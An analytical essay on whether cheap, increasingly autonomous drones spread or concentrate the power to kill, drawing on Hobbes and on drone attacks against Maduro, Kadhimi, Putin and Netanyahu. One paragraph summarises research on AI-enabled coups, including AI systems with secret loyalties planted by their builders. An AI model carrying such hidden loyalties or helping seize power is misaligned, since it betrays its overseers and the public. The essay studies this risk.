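# Cheap autonomous drones and whether they make rulers and ruled equally vulnerable

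## Equal vulnerability in Hobbes and two predictions about AI weapons

A drone is a vehicle, usually an aircraft, with no crew on board. In the early 2000s, armed drones were mostly large and expensive, and a few states flew them against enemies who could not shoot them down. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies came to rely on enormous numbers of small, cheap drones. Rebels, militias and criminal gangs in other countries use them as well. Software is taking over parts of the flying and aiming.

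Writers on artificial intelligence and politics disagree about how AI weapons will change the relation between governments and the people they govern. Many hold a concentration view, that AI weapons will give the power to kill to whoever owns the machines and the factories, because a ruler with robots no longer needs soldiers who might refuse an order. Others hold a diffusion view, that AI and cheap drones spread the power to kill so widely that someone with little money and few allies could kill even a president protected by walls and bodyguards.

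The diffusion view revives an idea on which the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes based his political theory in 1651. Hobbes held that people are close enough in power that anyone can kill anyone else, alone or with allies. He saw this rough equality as a danger and argued that people need government because of it. Governments have since become good at protecting the people who run them. If cheap drones are undoing that protection, rulers and ruled may be drifting towards mutual vulnerability, in which each can do the other grave harm and neither can prevent it.

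### Kinds of drone and degrees of autonomy

The word "drone" covers machines with little in common. Horowitz and Kahn (2026), in *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, suggest sorting them by the older weapon each one replaces and by how much losing it matters. Large drones such as Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 do the work of surveillance planes or attack helicopters and can cost millions of dollars. One-way attack drones are closer to cruise missiles because they fly a long way to a target and explode. Iran's Shahed-136, for example, costs between $20,000 and $50,000 and can fly up to 2,000 kilometres. First-person-view (FPV) drones are small machines that a pilot flies at shorter range through a camera feed, and the strike usually destroys the drone. Small surveillance drones find targets for all the others. The most expensive drones are uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside fighter jets. The argument about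 rulers and ruled mostly concerns FPV drones and one-way attack drones, since people without an air force can get them.

Autonomy comes in degrees. Most drones still have a human pilot, and *The future of war is the future of society* (2025), by the economics writer Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion, lists the drawbacks. Jamming can defeat the drone by using radio interference to cut its link to the operator or to satellite navigation. The pilot has to sit fairly near the enemy, and the supply of skilled pilots limits how many drones can fly at once. Terminal guidance removes some of the dependence on the pilot by having onboard software steer the drone over the last stretch to a target that a person has chosen. An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Full autonomy matters to both political predictions because it would let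 a handful of people launch an attack that now takes hundreds of pilots, and it would let a ruler do without the pilots.

### From equality to the sovereign

Hobbes argues at the start of chapter 13 of *The Leviathan* that although some people are plainly physically stronger than others, the difference is never big enough for one person to claim a good that another cannot claim as well. His evidence is that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, whether alone, through "secret machination", or in "confederacy" with people who face the same threat.

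In this passage, the weak kill the strong by stealth or by organising, not by winning a fair fight. Hobbes's equality therefore doesn't depend on equal physical strength, and anything that makes stealth or organisation harder makes people less equal. A lord who sleeps behind a locked door with paid guards outside is hard to surprise. Conspirators have to find and trust one another, and the rest of the chapter explains why trust is scarce. The diffusion view adds to Hobbes that a drone lets the attacker stay hidden and at a distance, and does work that used to take a band of confederates.

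Hobbes thinks people are even more equal in mind than in body. Prudence, he says, is only experience, and equal time gives equal experience to everyone who attends to the same things. He adds drily that the best sign of a fair distribution is that everyone is content with their share, as everyone is with their own wisdom. But he makes an exception for science, meaning skill with general and infallible rules, which "very few have and but in few things". The exception matters for weapons that come out of laboratories and chip factories, because if killing takes science, not everyone can do it. The diffusion view therefore depends on the science being built into a product that a person of ordinary prudence can buy and use.

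Hobbes argues that people with equal ability have equal hope of getting what they want. When two people want the same thing and cannot both have it, neither has reason to give way, and they become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a comfortable house must expect others to join forces and take it, and the successful invaders then face the same danger from others. Hobbes calls the resulting distrust "diffidence". The reasonable response, which he calls "anticipation", is to master as many people as possible, by force or trickery, until no remaining power is great enough to be a threat. Even people with modest ambitions must do this, because some others enjoy conquest for its own sake and will keep gaining power, and a person who only defends will not last. Besides gain and safety, people also fight for reputation, over "a word, a smile, a different opinion".

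Hobbes therefore describes the state of nature, in which people have no common power to keep them in check, as a state of war. He includes the long periods when nobody is fighting, because war lies in a known readiness to fight, much as bad weather lies less in a shower or two than in an inclination to rain over many days. The constant expectation of attack ruins life because people don't farm, build, sail or study when they are so unsure of enjoying the results.

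Hobbes argues that fear of death and the wish for comfort make people want peace, and that they can use reason to find terms for it. The terms must be enforced, however, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". In chapter 17 he considers and rejects three lesser remedies. A small alliance fails because a few extra men give the other side enough advantage to encourage an attack. A large crowd fails if each member follows private judgement, because a few people who agree can then defeat it. A union for one battle or one war falls apart after the victory. Hobbes concludes that everyone must covenant with everyone else to hand their strength to one man or one assembly, whose power then frightens them all into keeping the peace.

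Hobbes's covenant does not make the sovereign's body harder to kill. The sovereign is strong because many people lend their strength, and safe only while they keep lending it. Hobbes also notes that kings are always poised for war with one another, but that this does far less harm than war between individuals because their subjects can still work behind the frontier forts. For Hobbes, equal danger is bearable among a few organised states, but among individuals it is the catastrophe that government exists to end. Anyone who welcomes drones as a check on rulers therefore accepts his premise of equal vulnerability but rejects his conclusion. They need a separate argument for why shared danger would lead to restraint here, when in chapter 13 of Leviathan it makes people want to strike first.

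### Killing, deterring and ruling

Much of the debate about drones slides between three different powers: to kill someone, to deter someone, and to rule.

Killing is a matter of reach. The weakest man of chapter 13 has that much and no more.

Deterrence requires more than the ability to kill. The person under threat must know who is making the threat, believe that giving way will avert it, and expect that striking first will not remove it. Hobbes comes close to this when he asks how many allies a person needs. He answers that no fixed number will do; the group is large enough when an enemy who compares the two sides sees no advantage so conspicuous that it would tempt him to attack. Deterrence depends on what the enemy can see, but the stealth that lets a weak person kill a strong one hides the person with whom the strong one might have come to terms. A ruler who fears an unknown drone operator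 has nobody to make concessions to, and may treat a whole town or sect as suspects. Attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack, therefore matters as much to the politics of drones as to police work.

A ruler needs daily obedience from very many people, most of whom never see a weapon. Hobbes allows that a commonwealth can begin in conquest, when a victor spares the defeated on condition that they submit. Even then, the conqueror rules only because they keep submitting. If an assassin kills a ruler, a deputy, a general or a rival party may take over, and the killing itself doesn't let the assassin choose which.

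### The diffusion view

Put as a chain of premises, the diffusion view runs like this:

1. How widely force is spread in a society depends largely on how cheap and simple its best weapons are.
2. Accurate weapons that strike from a distance used to be expensive and hard to operate, and are now cheap, with much of the expertise built in.
3. Growing autonomy lowers the number of people an attack needs.
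4. Stopping a cheap drone usually costs more than sending one, and nobody can guard every place all the time.
5. Small groups, and eventually individuals, can therefore reach people whom only armies could reach before, rulers included.
6. Rulers who know this will have to govern on terms that those groups can accept.

None of the writers below makes the whole argument. Those who accept that small groups will be able to attack rulers tend to predict disorder, and the hopeful claim that rulers will respond by offering better terms has the fewest defenders.

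The link between cheap weapons and popular power goes back to George Orwell's article *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945. Orwell proposed as a general rule that ages tend towards despotism when the dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. Scores of countries could make rifles and smugglers could carry them, so Boers, Bulgars and Moroccans could fight for independence, sometimes successfully. But Orwell thought a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it", and he did not promise that cheap weapons bring freedom. He wrote that if the atomic bomb had been as easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock, it might have thrown the world back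 into barbarism, or it might have ended the centralised police state.

The main source for the claim about cost is the political scientist Michael Horowitz. Horowitz and Schwartz (2024), in *Stealth and Scale*, explain why the United States had a near-monopoly on accurate long-range strike for decades. A state needed satellites or aircraft to find the target, ships or planes to attack from, and guided munitions to hit it. Most of these were expensive, and using them together took highly trained people. The paper's data on eight technologies, from submarines to satellites, show a large American lead since at least the late 1980s. Since then, better manufacturing, access to commercial satellites, AI and the spread of guidance know-how have put the basics within reach of middling states such as Iran and armed groups such as Yemen's Houthis.

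Horowitz calls the result "precise mass", which Horowitz and Kahn define as the high-volume use of cheap, accurate and increasingly autonomous systems. They estimate that air defence often costs five to a hundred times as much as the drone it targets. Military analysts use the term "cost-exchange ratio" for the cost of what an attack destroys, or of the defence against it, divided by the cost of the attack. Here the ratio favours whoever sends the drone, which need not be the weaker side. The United States, for example, copied the Shahed and took its own version through procurement in eighteen months. Horowitz and Schwartz point out that submarines and stealthy aircraft also keep their value, because an enemy has to find them before it can hit them. These articles are about wars between organised forces, and applying them to a citizen who threatens a president requires further argument.

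Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of terrorism, contrasts closed technological revolutions with open ones in *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age*. In the closed revolution of the twentieth century, governments could keep nuclear weapons and radar to themselves because these took heavy investment and secrecy laws protected them. In an open revolution, dangerous technologies spread through ordinary commerce to hobbyists and consumers as well as professionals. Her precedent is dynamite, an industrial product that helped start modern terrorism in Europe within a few years of its invention. She argues that small groups can now mobilise people, strike at a distance and make complicated systems work together, all of which once took a national army. According to the summary of her book *Power to the People* (2020), ordinary people now have access to means of mass violence that states used to monopolise.

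Dynamite is an awkward precedent for anyone who hopes that cheap weapons will lead to better government. Cronin's account of it is about terrorism and doesn't mention rulers who came to terms with the people they ruled. In *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a scholarly exchange on Cronin's book, the political scientist Deborah Avant objected that Cronin sets order against anarchy and assumes that the state is on the side of order. Avant wrote that new technology equips malevolent governments too, citing, for example, the targeted killings that states have carried out with drones. The objection seems right, and it applies well beyond this book, because we can learn little from counting who has newly gained a weapon unless we also consider what those who already had it gained from it.

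The most extreme version comes from Phil Torres, who studies global catastrophic risks. Writing in Nautilus, Torres borrows the word "omniviolence" from the political scientist Daniel Deudney and measures the trend by the ratio of killers to killed. Torres illustrates it with a scenario by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which three people release ten million tiny autonomous drones on a city. If a tenth of the drones each killed one person, three people would have killed a million. No such attack has happened. Russell remarks that a million guns are no use without a million soldiers, but full autonomy would let a few people use millions of weapons at once.

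Following Hobbes, Torres argues that people accept a state because it acts as referee and punishes those who attack them. If anyone anywhere can attack anyone else, the state cannot do that job, and the war of all against all returns. Torres then considers the philosopher Nick Bostrom's answer, universal surveillance with cheap cameras and AI, and finds it dystopian but possibly better than repeated catastrophe. It is striking that an argument about the spread of power leads to this option, because a government that watches everybody concentrates power about as much as possible. Torres also accepts that defence may improve faster than attack, in which case the prediction fails.

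A milder and more hopeful version concerns rebellion. In *Ukraine Changed How I Think About Civil War*, Barbara Walter (2026), a scholar of civil wars, asked whether citizens fighting an oppressive regime would now have the edge. Her first thought was yes, at least in the United States, where most technical talent works in universities, start-ups and private companies rather than the Pentagon. She offers that only as a first thought, under the subtitle "I wish I hadn't thought this through."

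### The concentration view

The concentration view starts from the people whom a ruler needs:

1. Coercing a whole population has always taken many armed people, who can refuse, desert or change sides.
2. Autonomous weapons carry out the orders of whoever controls them.
3. Such weapons come from factories, computing power and capital, which few people own, so the number of people willing to fight counts for less.
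4. Automation of the wider economy also reduces what a ruler needs from the population in labour and taxes.
5. A small group that controls the machines can therefore coerce a population that does not consent.

An early statement of the concentration view is *Near-Term Risk*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong about a talk by the novelist Daniel Suarez. Suarez had warned that robots able to kill without a human decision would let a few people upset the balance between governments and citizens. The post adds that drones don't have to be convinced to obey, whereas even Hitler had to convince his soldiers. A reader replied that machines would not torture and rape on their own initiative, as human soldiers do, and that their orders leave a record. This is a fair point about cruelty in war, but it does not address the danger of a tyrant's orders. The post also mentions that Suarez's fiction offers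 diffusion as a remedy for concentration, with citizens keeping the government in check by making comparable weapons of their own.

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an April 2026 essay on the same forum, places the argument in a longer history. Armoured horsemen needed long training and suited aristocracies. Gunpowder shifted the advantage to masses of men, and knights could no longer count on putting down peasant revolts. The author suspects that the next shift will reverse this. States may no longer need popularity to keep up their supply of weapons, robot soldiers may follow orders that humans would balk at, and finding and killing dissenters may become cheap. Old empires recruited police from one people to hold down another, because resentment made them harsher. Autonomous weapons would serve the same purpose at any scale, and nobody could bribe them. The author expects mass protest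 to become easy to ignore, but thinks a lone hacker or saboteur could still disrupt large systems.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how someone might use AI to seize power. A coup has normally needed the cooperation, or at least the passivity, of many soldiers and officials, whom advanced AI could replace. The paper describes the danger from AI systems loyal to one leader, from systems with secret loyalties planted by their builders, and from a small group that keeps the strongest capabilities to itself. In the terms of the previous pages, its argument is about ruling rather than killing, the subject of most of the diffusion literature. Weapons are only part of the argument, since a plotter would also want AI to plan, to persuade and to run the offices of state afterwards.

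Noah Smith defends the claim about factories most clearly. In Noahpinion, he argues that a farmer with two weeks of training and a gun could shoot a nobleman who had trained all his life, and that for centuries afterwards armies needed farmers. Drones, he says, will make war depend on capital and technical knowledge, and China, perhaps alone, has mastered every part of the supply chain. First Things' *The New Gunpowder*, a short commentary on Smith, draws the political lesson that whoever controls the robots rules. A Hoover Institution analysis supports the industrial part of Smith's argument. It argues that cheap weapons add to military power only if their owner can field, replace and adapt them quickly, which low cost alone does not make possible. A group that can buy ten drones may not be able to replace ten a day. In *AI warfare and power*, Marriage similarly argues that companies and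 people in rich nations design and own the systems, armies try them out on populations in poorer nations, and the global hierarchy survives "occasional reversals".

### The engineer and the executive

The best-known images of the two views appear together in a reader's comment on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*. The reader argues that liberty came when the most effective fighters belonged to a large, skilled and fairly well-off class, so that the state had to ask what that class wanted. Untrained peasants with guns did not bring it. The heavy infantry of Athens were also its voters, whereas chariots, which few could build, kept power with a small elite. On this view, how well people live in the coming age will depend on whether war is dominated by a young middle-class engineer flying an FPV drone or an executive in command of an AI model worth billions of dollars. If the engineer dominates,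 the strongest nations will be those that give such people hope and a reason to serve. If the executive does, states will reorganise around perhaps a few hundred powerful people in technology and some thousands of gifted engineers, and will watch and manipulate everyone else.

The engineers in the reply differ from Hobbes's weak man because their leverage comes from the state needing them to win its wars, not from any threat to a minister. They would lose this bargaining power once drones no longer needed pilots. An assassin's power does not depend on the state needing him, and full autonomy would increase it. Progress in autonomy could therefore weaken the hopeful form of the diffusion view while strengthening the frightening one.

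Another reader doubted that weapons shape politics. This reader wrote that longbowmen, pikemen and gunpowder had begun to challenge mounted knights by about 1200 and had convincingly beaten them by about 1500, yet democracy had not followed. The objection also applies to Orwell, who had listed the longbow among the democratic weapons. Cheap arms may be one condition of popular government, but on this record it can take centuries to follow, and much of the explanation must lie in taxation, literacy and organisation.

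A longer dispute in the same thread was about whether the power to kill people is enough to rule them. One participant argued that the hardest part of any occupation is persuading the conquered that the government is legitimate, because a modern economy yields little to a ruler whom the population resists, and that robots are no better at this than soldiers. Another replied that a state that wanted only minerals could have its robots hold the mines and ignore the people around them. The first participant answered that no number of robots can secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the owner is willing to kill or displace nearly all of it. A third reader said the whole question depends on that willingness, which is probably correct. The concentration view is strongest for a regime that wants little from its people and is willing to do anything to them, and weakest for one that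 needs their labor.

The two views are also less opposed than they are made out to be. One concerns how easily subjects can hurt a ruler, the other how easily a ruler can hurt subjects, and both can become easier at the same time. With guns, power depended on numbers, because a thousand rifles needed a thousand people who agreed to carry them. In Hobbes's terms, the rifle worked by confederacy. A cheap drone is better suited to secret machination, and it can serve a small ruling circle as well as a small band of plotters. Whether the result is equality depends heavily on protection. If a ruler can buy safety from drones and a market trader cannot, cheap drones make the two less equally vulnerable than before.

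### Four questions for the cases

The argument so far has relied on history, scenarios and analogy. Attacks and wars have since provided evidence, and it helps to ask the same questions about each case.

1. Who had the weapon? A drone in the hands of a militia may have come from a government that supplied the design, the parts or the training, as Iran did for the Houthis. Then the case shows a state at work through others, and says less about the power of the weak.

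2. Whom could it reach? A soldier in a trench, a fuel depot and a woman at a bus stop are all far easier to hit than a head of state whose movements are secret. An attack on a ruler that failed still counts as evidence, both about the weapon and about the guards.

3. What did protection cost, and who could afford it? The price includes jammers and interceptors, and also the speeches a leader no longer gives outdoors. This is where Orwell's proviso comes in, since an answer that only the powerful can pay for leaves the weapon's claws pointing at everyone else.

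4. Did it change who rules, or on what terms? A death at the top may bring in a successor with the same policies. Terms can shift without any death, through a concession or a ceasefire, and they can shift against the ruled, when a frightened government answers an attack with wider surveillance and more arrests.

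## The drone attack on Nicolás Maduro in Caracas, 2018

On 4 August 2018 Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, was giving a televised speech in central Caracas for the 81st anniversary of the National Guard. Guardsmen stood in ranks in front of him on Avenida Bolívar. At about 5:40 p.m. something exploded in the air near the parade. Bodyguards rushed to cover Maduro with ballistic shields, and seconds later there was a second explosion a few streets away. Viewers saw hundreds of guardsmen run before the broadcast cut out. The blasts injured seven guardsmen, or eight by some later counts. Maduro was unhurt, and nobody died.

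In a CNN investigation, *Inside the August plot to kill Maduro with drones*, Paton Walsh, Gallón and colleagues (2019) called the attack the first known attempt to kill a head of state with a retail drone. Vice's *Remember When Someone Tried to Assassinate the Venezuelan President Using Explosive Drones?* suggested that it could be an early sign of a new era. The attack looks close to an ideal case for the diffusion view, since a few dissidents with shop-bought machines seem to have got near a president surrounded by his own troops. Whether it is one depends on who sent the drones, and people disagreed about that from the first evening.

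### Rival accounts of the two explosions

The interior minister, Néstor Reverol, blamed two Matrice 600s, a large commercial model made by the Chinese company DJI, according to DroneDJ's *Video footage claims to show one of the drones exploding* (2018). He said they missed because the military had pushed one off course electronically and the other had crashed into an apartment building two blocks away, according to an article on the website of the Washington Office on Latin America (WOLA). The communications minister, Jorge Rodríguez, instead counted three drones and later announced that someone had set one of them off from the United States. He also said that the troops had kept their ranks, although Venezuelans had just seen them scatter. Maduro accused right-wing opponents and Juan Manuel Santos, the outgoing president of Colombia. The Colombian government replied that Santos had been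 busy with his granddaughter's baptism.

Firefighters at the scene first said that gas had exploded in a nearby apartment building. That would explain the fire there, but not the explosion above the parade.

Many of Maduro's opponents thought he had arranged the attack himself. Julio Borges, an opposition leader exiled in Bogotá, called it a "farce" meant to justify persecution. John Bolton, then the US national security adviser, suggested the next morning that it might be a pretext. Juan Guaidó, who declared himself interim president in 2019, told CNN he suspected "something internal, done by the government". They could all name a motive for Maduro to stage the attack, but none produced evidence that he had. The government made the suspicion hard to dispel by detaining eleven journalists around the time of the attack and letting no independent investigator in.

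Claims of responsibility didn't settle whether the attack was real either. An exile risks very little by claiming an attack on an unpopular president. A reader responding to Asia Times' *Was the Maduro drone attack a fake?* (2018) argued that the biggest proof of a real attack was that a group had publicly claimed it, but several had. One of them, the "National Movement of Soldiers in T-shirts", said that snipers had shot its drones down, according to DroneLife, but Reverol explained the failure differently. A former police chief told Reuters that he had largely organised the attack, then tweeted a day later that he "didn't do anything".

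The best early evidence came from Bellingcat, a group that investigates events from public video and photographs. DroneDJ's *Analysis supports claim drones were used in assassination attempt of President Maduro* quotes its conclusion that two drones approached the parade, both probably carrying explosives. One exploded near the parade, while the other crashed and then probably exploded. A longer extract on UAS Vision, a drone news site, adds that the crash came about 14 seconds after the first explosion, about 400 metres from the stage, and most likely caused the fire that the firefighters described. The firefighters were therefore probably right that an apartment had burned but wrong about the cause. Bellingcat wrote that it could not accurately attribute the attack without further information.

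In March 2019 a man who would not give his name told CNN that he had helped organise the attack with a group that included defectors from the Venezuelan army. He said that they had bought the drones online and prepared in Colombia, without the Colombian government's involvement. He accepted that they could have killed bystanders, saying, "That was the risk we had to take." He said that both drones exploded too early because the signal blockers that protect the president came back on.

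Paton Walsh and colleagues found that the government's account matched parts of this story, including the flight paths. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Rodríguez had shown a map of the supposed flight path on national television seven months earlier, where anyone could have learned it. The man's phone videos are stronger evidence. They show a group handling and practising with drones, but they don't prove that those drones flew over Avenida Bolívar. He also claimed that US officials met him three times after the attack, but CNN found no proof of that.

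The theory that Maduro staged the attack has lost ground. David Smilde of WOLA thought it looked too amateurish to be the government's work. US officials briefed on the intelligence later told CNN that they believed it was a real attack that went wrong, even though their government was hostile to Maduro and had at first suggested it was fake. A president who wanted to look strong would also have been unlikely to stage an event in which his soldiers abandoned him on live television.

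In December 2017, the Venezuelan rebel leader Óscar Pérez said that two men were selling information to the government. Maduro later named both men as financiers or planners of the attack. If Pérez was right, the plot may have been genuine and the government may still have known about it.

It is reasonably certain that two drones carrying explosives flew towards the parade, and that one injured guardsmen and the other hit a building. A conspiracy of military defectors is the most likely explanation, but no independent investigator has confirmed it. It is unclear who paid for the attack, how much the state knew beforehand, and whether jamming, gunfire or poor flying saved Maduro.

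### The price of the drones and of the defence

DJI launched the Matrice 600 in 2016 at a list price of about $4,600, so a pair cost less than $10,000. Two days after the attack, Ax (2018) noted in the Reuters article *Apparent Attack in Venezuela Highlights Risk of Drone Strikes* that prices of commercial drones in general had been falling. Venezuela was deep in economic crisis, but its government still took in billions of dollars a year from oil and paid for an army, a presidential guard, electronic defences and two feared intelligence services.

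This comparison makes the diffusion view look stronger than it is, because the attackers needed more than drones. Peter W. Singer, a specialist on drones at the New America Foundation, told Vice that "it is harder to get the bomb than it is to get the drone". If the organiser's story is true, the plot also took weeks of preparation in another country, a smuggling route and people with military training. Hobbes wrote that the weakest man could kill the strongest by "secret machination" or by "confederacy with others", and these conspirators needed both.

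The cost-exchange ratio also works differently here than in air defence, because a signal blocker can be reused and a missile cannot. If jamming did stop the drones, the state used up almost nothing. The attackers lost both drones and, once the arrests began, much of their network.

### Arrests, confessions and sentences

In *Venezuela Says Drone Attack Targeted President Maduro*, Forero and Vyas quoted Eric Farnsworth of the Council of the Americas, who predicted early on that Maduro could use the incident to detain his foes and tighten his grip on the military. Police arrested six people within a day, and by 22 August the prosecutor general had named 43 suspects and charged 25. Serving generals were among the people drawn into the case, according to Briefly's *Up to 30 years in jail for ex-MP, 16 others*.

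The best-known prisoner was Juan Requesens, an opposition member of the National Assembly. Agents of SEBIN, the civilian intelligence service, seized him and his sister on 7 August and later released her. The constitution allowed only the Supreme Tribunal, with the Assembly's consent, to order a deputy's arrest, but a rival assembly loyal to Maduro removed Requesens's immunity the next day. Rodríguez then broadcast a video in which Requesens said Borges had asked him to help a man cross from Venezuela to Colombia. Requesens gave no details of any attack. He told his lawyer that he did not remember recording a confession, and the prosecution never submitted the videos as evidence.

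The UN Human Rights Council's *Detailed findings of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2020) reports that SEBIN officers allegedly drugged him to make him confess. Christopher Figuera, a former director of SEBIN, confirmed to the UN investigators that the service had used this method. Figuera is an imperfect witness, since he took over SEBIN two months after the video and later joined a failed coup against Maduro. The investigators acknowledged that he wished to incriminate the president, but said other insiders supported parts of his account. They also classed the detention as an enforced disappearance because of how SEBIN carried it out, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Maduro’s Regime Commits Crimes Against Humanity. What Now?* (2020).

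Fernando Albán, a city councillor from the same party as Requesens, died in SEBIN's custody in October 2018, three days after agents arrested him over the plot. Officials called his death a suicide. The UN investigators wrote that forensic information raised doubts about that conclusion.

In August 2022 a court sentenced 17 people, twelve of them to the maximum term of 30 years. Requesens received eight years for conspiracy. *Venezuela opposition leader sentenced to 8 years in prison* (Sequera, 2022) reports that his family and Guaidó denied he had taken part. Three more defendants received 30 years that December, according to The Malaysian Insight's *3 get 30 years’ jail for drone attack on Venezuelan leader*. They included María Delgado Tabosky and her husband Juan Carlos Marrufo, whose arrests a UN working group had called arbitrary. Amnesty International's *Life detained* (2023) presents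 the couple's case as one of nine emblematic cases of political detention and identifies Delgado as the sister of a retired serviceman.

Another of Amnesty's cases is Emirlendris Benítez, who sold clothes, shoes and cosmetics in the city of Barquisimeto. She was four months pregnant when, soon after the attack, police stopped a car on a motorway with her partner and two other people in it. Her defence has always said that she knew nothing of any plot. Infobae's *Quién es Emirlendris Benítez, la ex presa política venezolana* (2026) reports that she alleged torture, lost the pregnancy and received a 30-year sentence. She left prison in August 2026, after eight years.

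UN investigators traced SEBIN's torture of political detainees mostly to the years from 2014 to 2018, so its agents already had their methods when the drone attack happened. The attack gave prosecutors a charge, attempted murder of the president, that they could extend to deputies, officers, relatives and passengers in a car.

The attack did not make Maduro popular. Reuters reporters found only a few hundred people at a rally for him two days later, and several said they were under orders to attend. The attack also did not visibly weaken his hold on office. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum notes in its account of the Venezuelan crisis that he outlasted Guaidó's challenge in 2019. He stayed in office until US forces seized him in January 2026, in a raid that Airwars has documented.

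### The case against the four questions

The Caracas attack is better evidence for the diffusion view than most cases when it comes to who had the weapon, provided the organiser told the truth. The attackers bought their drones online as ordinary customers. Maduro blamed Colombia without proving it, and the organiser denied that Colombia was involved. But soldiers trained by the Venezuelan state seem to have been central to the plot, and few ordinary citizens could have replaced them.

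The drones came near Maduro, but CNN judged that neither got close enough to kill him, even though he was speaking outdoors at a known time and place, about as exposed as a president gets. They did reach the guardsmen on parade and, according to a neighbour, a girl in the apartment block, who went to hospital. Drones with this capability make bystanders more vulnerable before they make the ruler more vulnerable.

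Protection was just as unequal. Maduro had signal blockers, shields and bodyguards, while the people in the apartment block had none of these. If the arrests were also part of his protection, as he would presumably have said, then people such as Benítez suffered for much of it.

The 2018 attackers won no concession from the government. Venezuela released her and many others only eight years later. Jamaica Observer's *Venezuela frees more political prisoners amid post-Maduro talks* (2026) connects those releases to negotiations after Maduro's fall, so they followed intervention by the world's strongest military power.

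The attackers had hardly asked Maduro for concessions. The group Soldiers in T-shirts announced, "We demonstrated that they are vulnerable," and added that success was "just a question of time". It offered him no terms, so he could not have made himself safe from the group by easing his rule. Several groups claimed the attack, so he could not have known whom to bargain with. He blamed the organised opposition. An attack on his life might conceivably have frightened him into moderation, but there is no sign that it did.

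### A believable attack

Bruno Oliveira Martins and Kristin Bergtora Sandvik, writing for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argued that the case matters even if nobody ever establishes the truth. Either someone tried to kill a president with small drones, or someone invented the attempt and expected people to believe it. Even if the attempt was invented, political actors considered such an attack "believable", and acting on that belief made it more credible to everyone else.

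Two days after the explosions in Caracas, Colombia's aviation authority banned drones within two nautical miles of the square in Bogotá where Iván Duque was about to become president. The culprits were still unknown, and people disputed whether there had been an attack at all. Rulers may therefore start acting as if they are vulnerable well before anyone has killed one of them with a drone.

Martins and Sandvik go further and call an attack of this kind relatively easy to plan and very hard to prevent. The Caracas attack supports only part of that claim, since it failed and the guards' equipment may have been the reason. Singer took a calmer view in Vice. He compared the attack to what he called the first assassination attempt using a horseless carriage, against the Ottoman sultan in 1905, and expected guards to adapt to drones as they had to vehicles.

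Belief in the threat of drone attacks is useful to rulers as well as to their enemies. A drone attack leaves no gunman in the crowd for witnesses to describe, so a government that controls the scene can blame whomever it likes, and people who distrust that government can dismiss a real attack as staged. In Caracas, the government assigned blame and skeptics called the attack staged within a day, before anyone outside the government had examined the wreckage.

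## Later drone attacks on leaders and how leaders are guarded

Since the Caracas attack, drones have damaged the homes of two prime ministers and exploded over the Kremlin. Governments have also announced attacks and plots that are harder to verify. None of them killed a leader. Most of the attackers probably had state backing, so these cases are weaker evidence that drones empower the weak than the low price of drones might suggest.

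### Baghdad, Moscow and Caesarea

Early on 7 November 2021, drones carrying explosives attacked the Baghdad residence of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi. At least one got past his guards, injured several of them and damaged the house. Kadhimi was at home, and soon appeared on television with a bandaged hand. Parties close to Iran had lost many seats in an election the month before, and their supporters had fought the security forces near his residence two days before the attack. Nobody claimed the attack. Iraqi security officials told Reuters that militias backed by Iran had carried it out with Iranian-made drones, though they doubted that Tehran had approved it. Government investigators accused nobody in their first findings.

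If those officials were right, the attackers had some power already. The militias they suspected belonged to an umbrella force paid by the Iraqi state, so men on the government's payroll would have attacked its head with weapons from a neighbouring country. Kadhimi stayed in office for almost another year, then lost the post after bargaining in parliament to a candidate the pro-Iranian parties preferred. Those parties got much of what they wanted, mainly because a rival bloc had given up its seats.

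On the night of 3 May 2023 two drones flew at the Kremlin, and one exploded above the dome of the Senate Palace, part of the president's official seat. Nobody was hurt, and Vladimir Putin was elsewhere. Russia called it a Ukrainian attempt on his life and then accused the United States of directing it. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, denied that Ukraine was involved, and some Western analysts suspected that Russia had staged the attack. Later that month American officials told the New York Times that a Ukrainian military or intelligence unit was probably responsible, but they had low confidence in that judgement. Video leaves little doubt that the drones were there. Whoever sent them probably did not expect to kill Putin by setting off a small charge over a palace roof at night. If it was Ukraine, it was more likely showing that it could reach the Kremlin.

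The evidence is much firmer for the attack on Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu's private house in Caesarea on 19 October 2024, because Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that Iran arms and finances, claimed it. Hezbollah was then at war with Israel. Three drones crossed from Lebanon, and one hit the house while Netanyahu and his wife were away. Photographs showed a damaged bedroom window. Netanyahu blamed Iran's agents, while Iran's mission to the United Nations said that Hezbollah had acted. He made no concession in response. Israel and Hezbollah agreed to a ceasefire within six weeks, but by then Israel had killed most of Hezbollah's leadership, which explains the timing far better than the attack on the house does.

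### The disputed attack on Putin's residence

On 29 December 2025 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Ukraine had sent 91 long-range drones at one of Putin's residences, in the Novgorod region, and that air defences had destroyed all of them. He said Russia would revise its position in the peace talks. Zelensky, who had met Donald Trump in Florida the day before, called the story a fabrication meant to wreck the negotiations.

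Putin told Trump by telephone that the residence had been attacked, and Trump at first said he was very angry. American newspapers then reported that the CIA had found no attempt on the residence, and in early January Trump said he did not believe the strike had happened. Russia's defence ministry showed wreckage and said it had given flight data to the Americans. The wreckage proves little, because Ukrainian drones often cross that part of Russia on the way to other targets. On the public evidence, the attack probably did not happen.

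The Novgorod claim supports Martins and Sandvik's point that even an invented attack can matter if people believe it. The claim briefly turned an American president against Ukraine during negotiations, although nobody outside the Russian government had confirmed it.

### Two alleged plots against Trump's government

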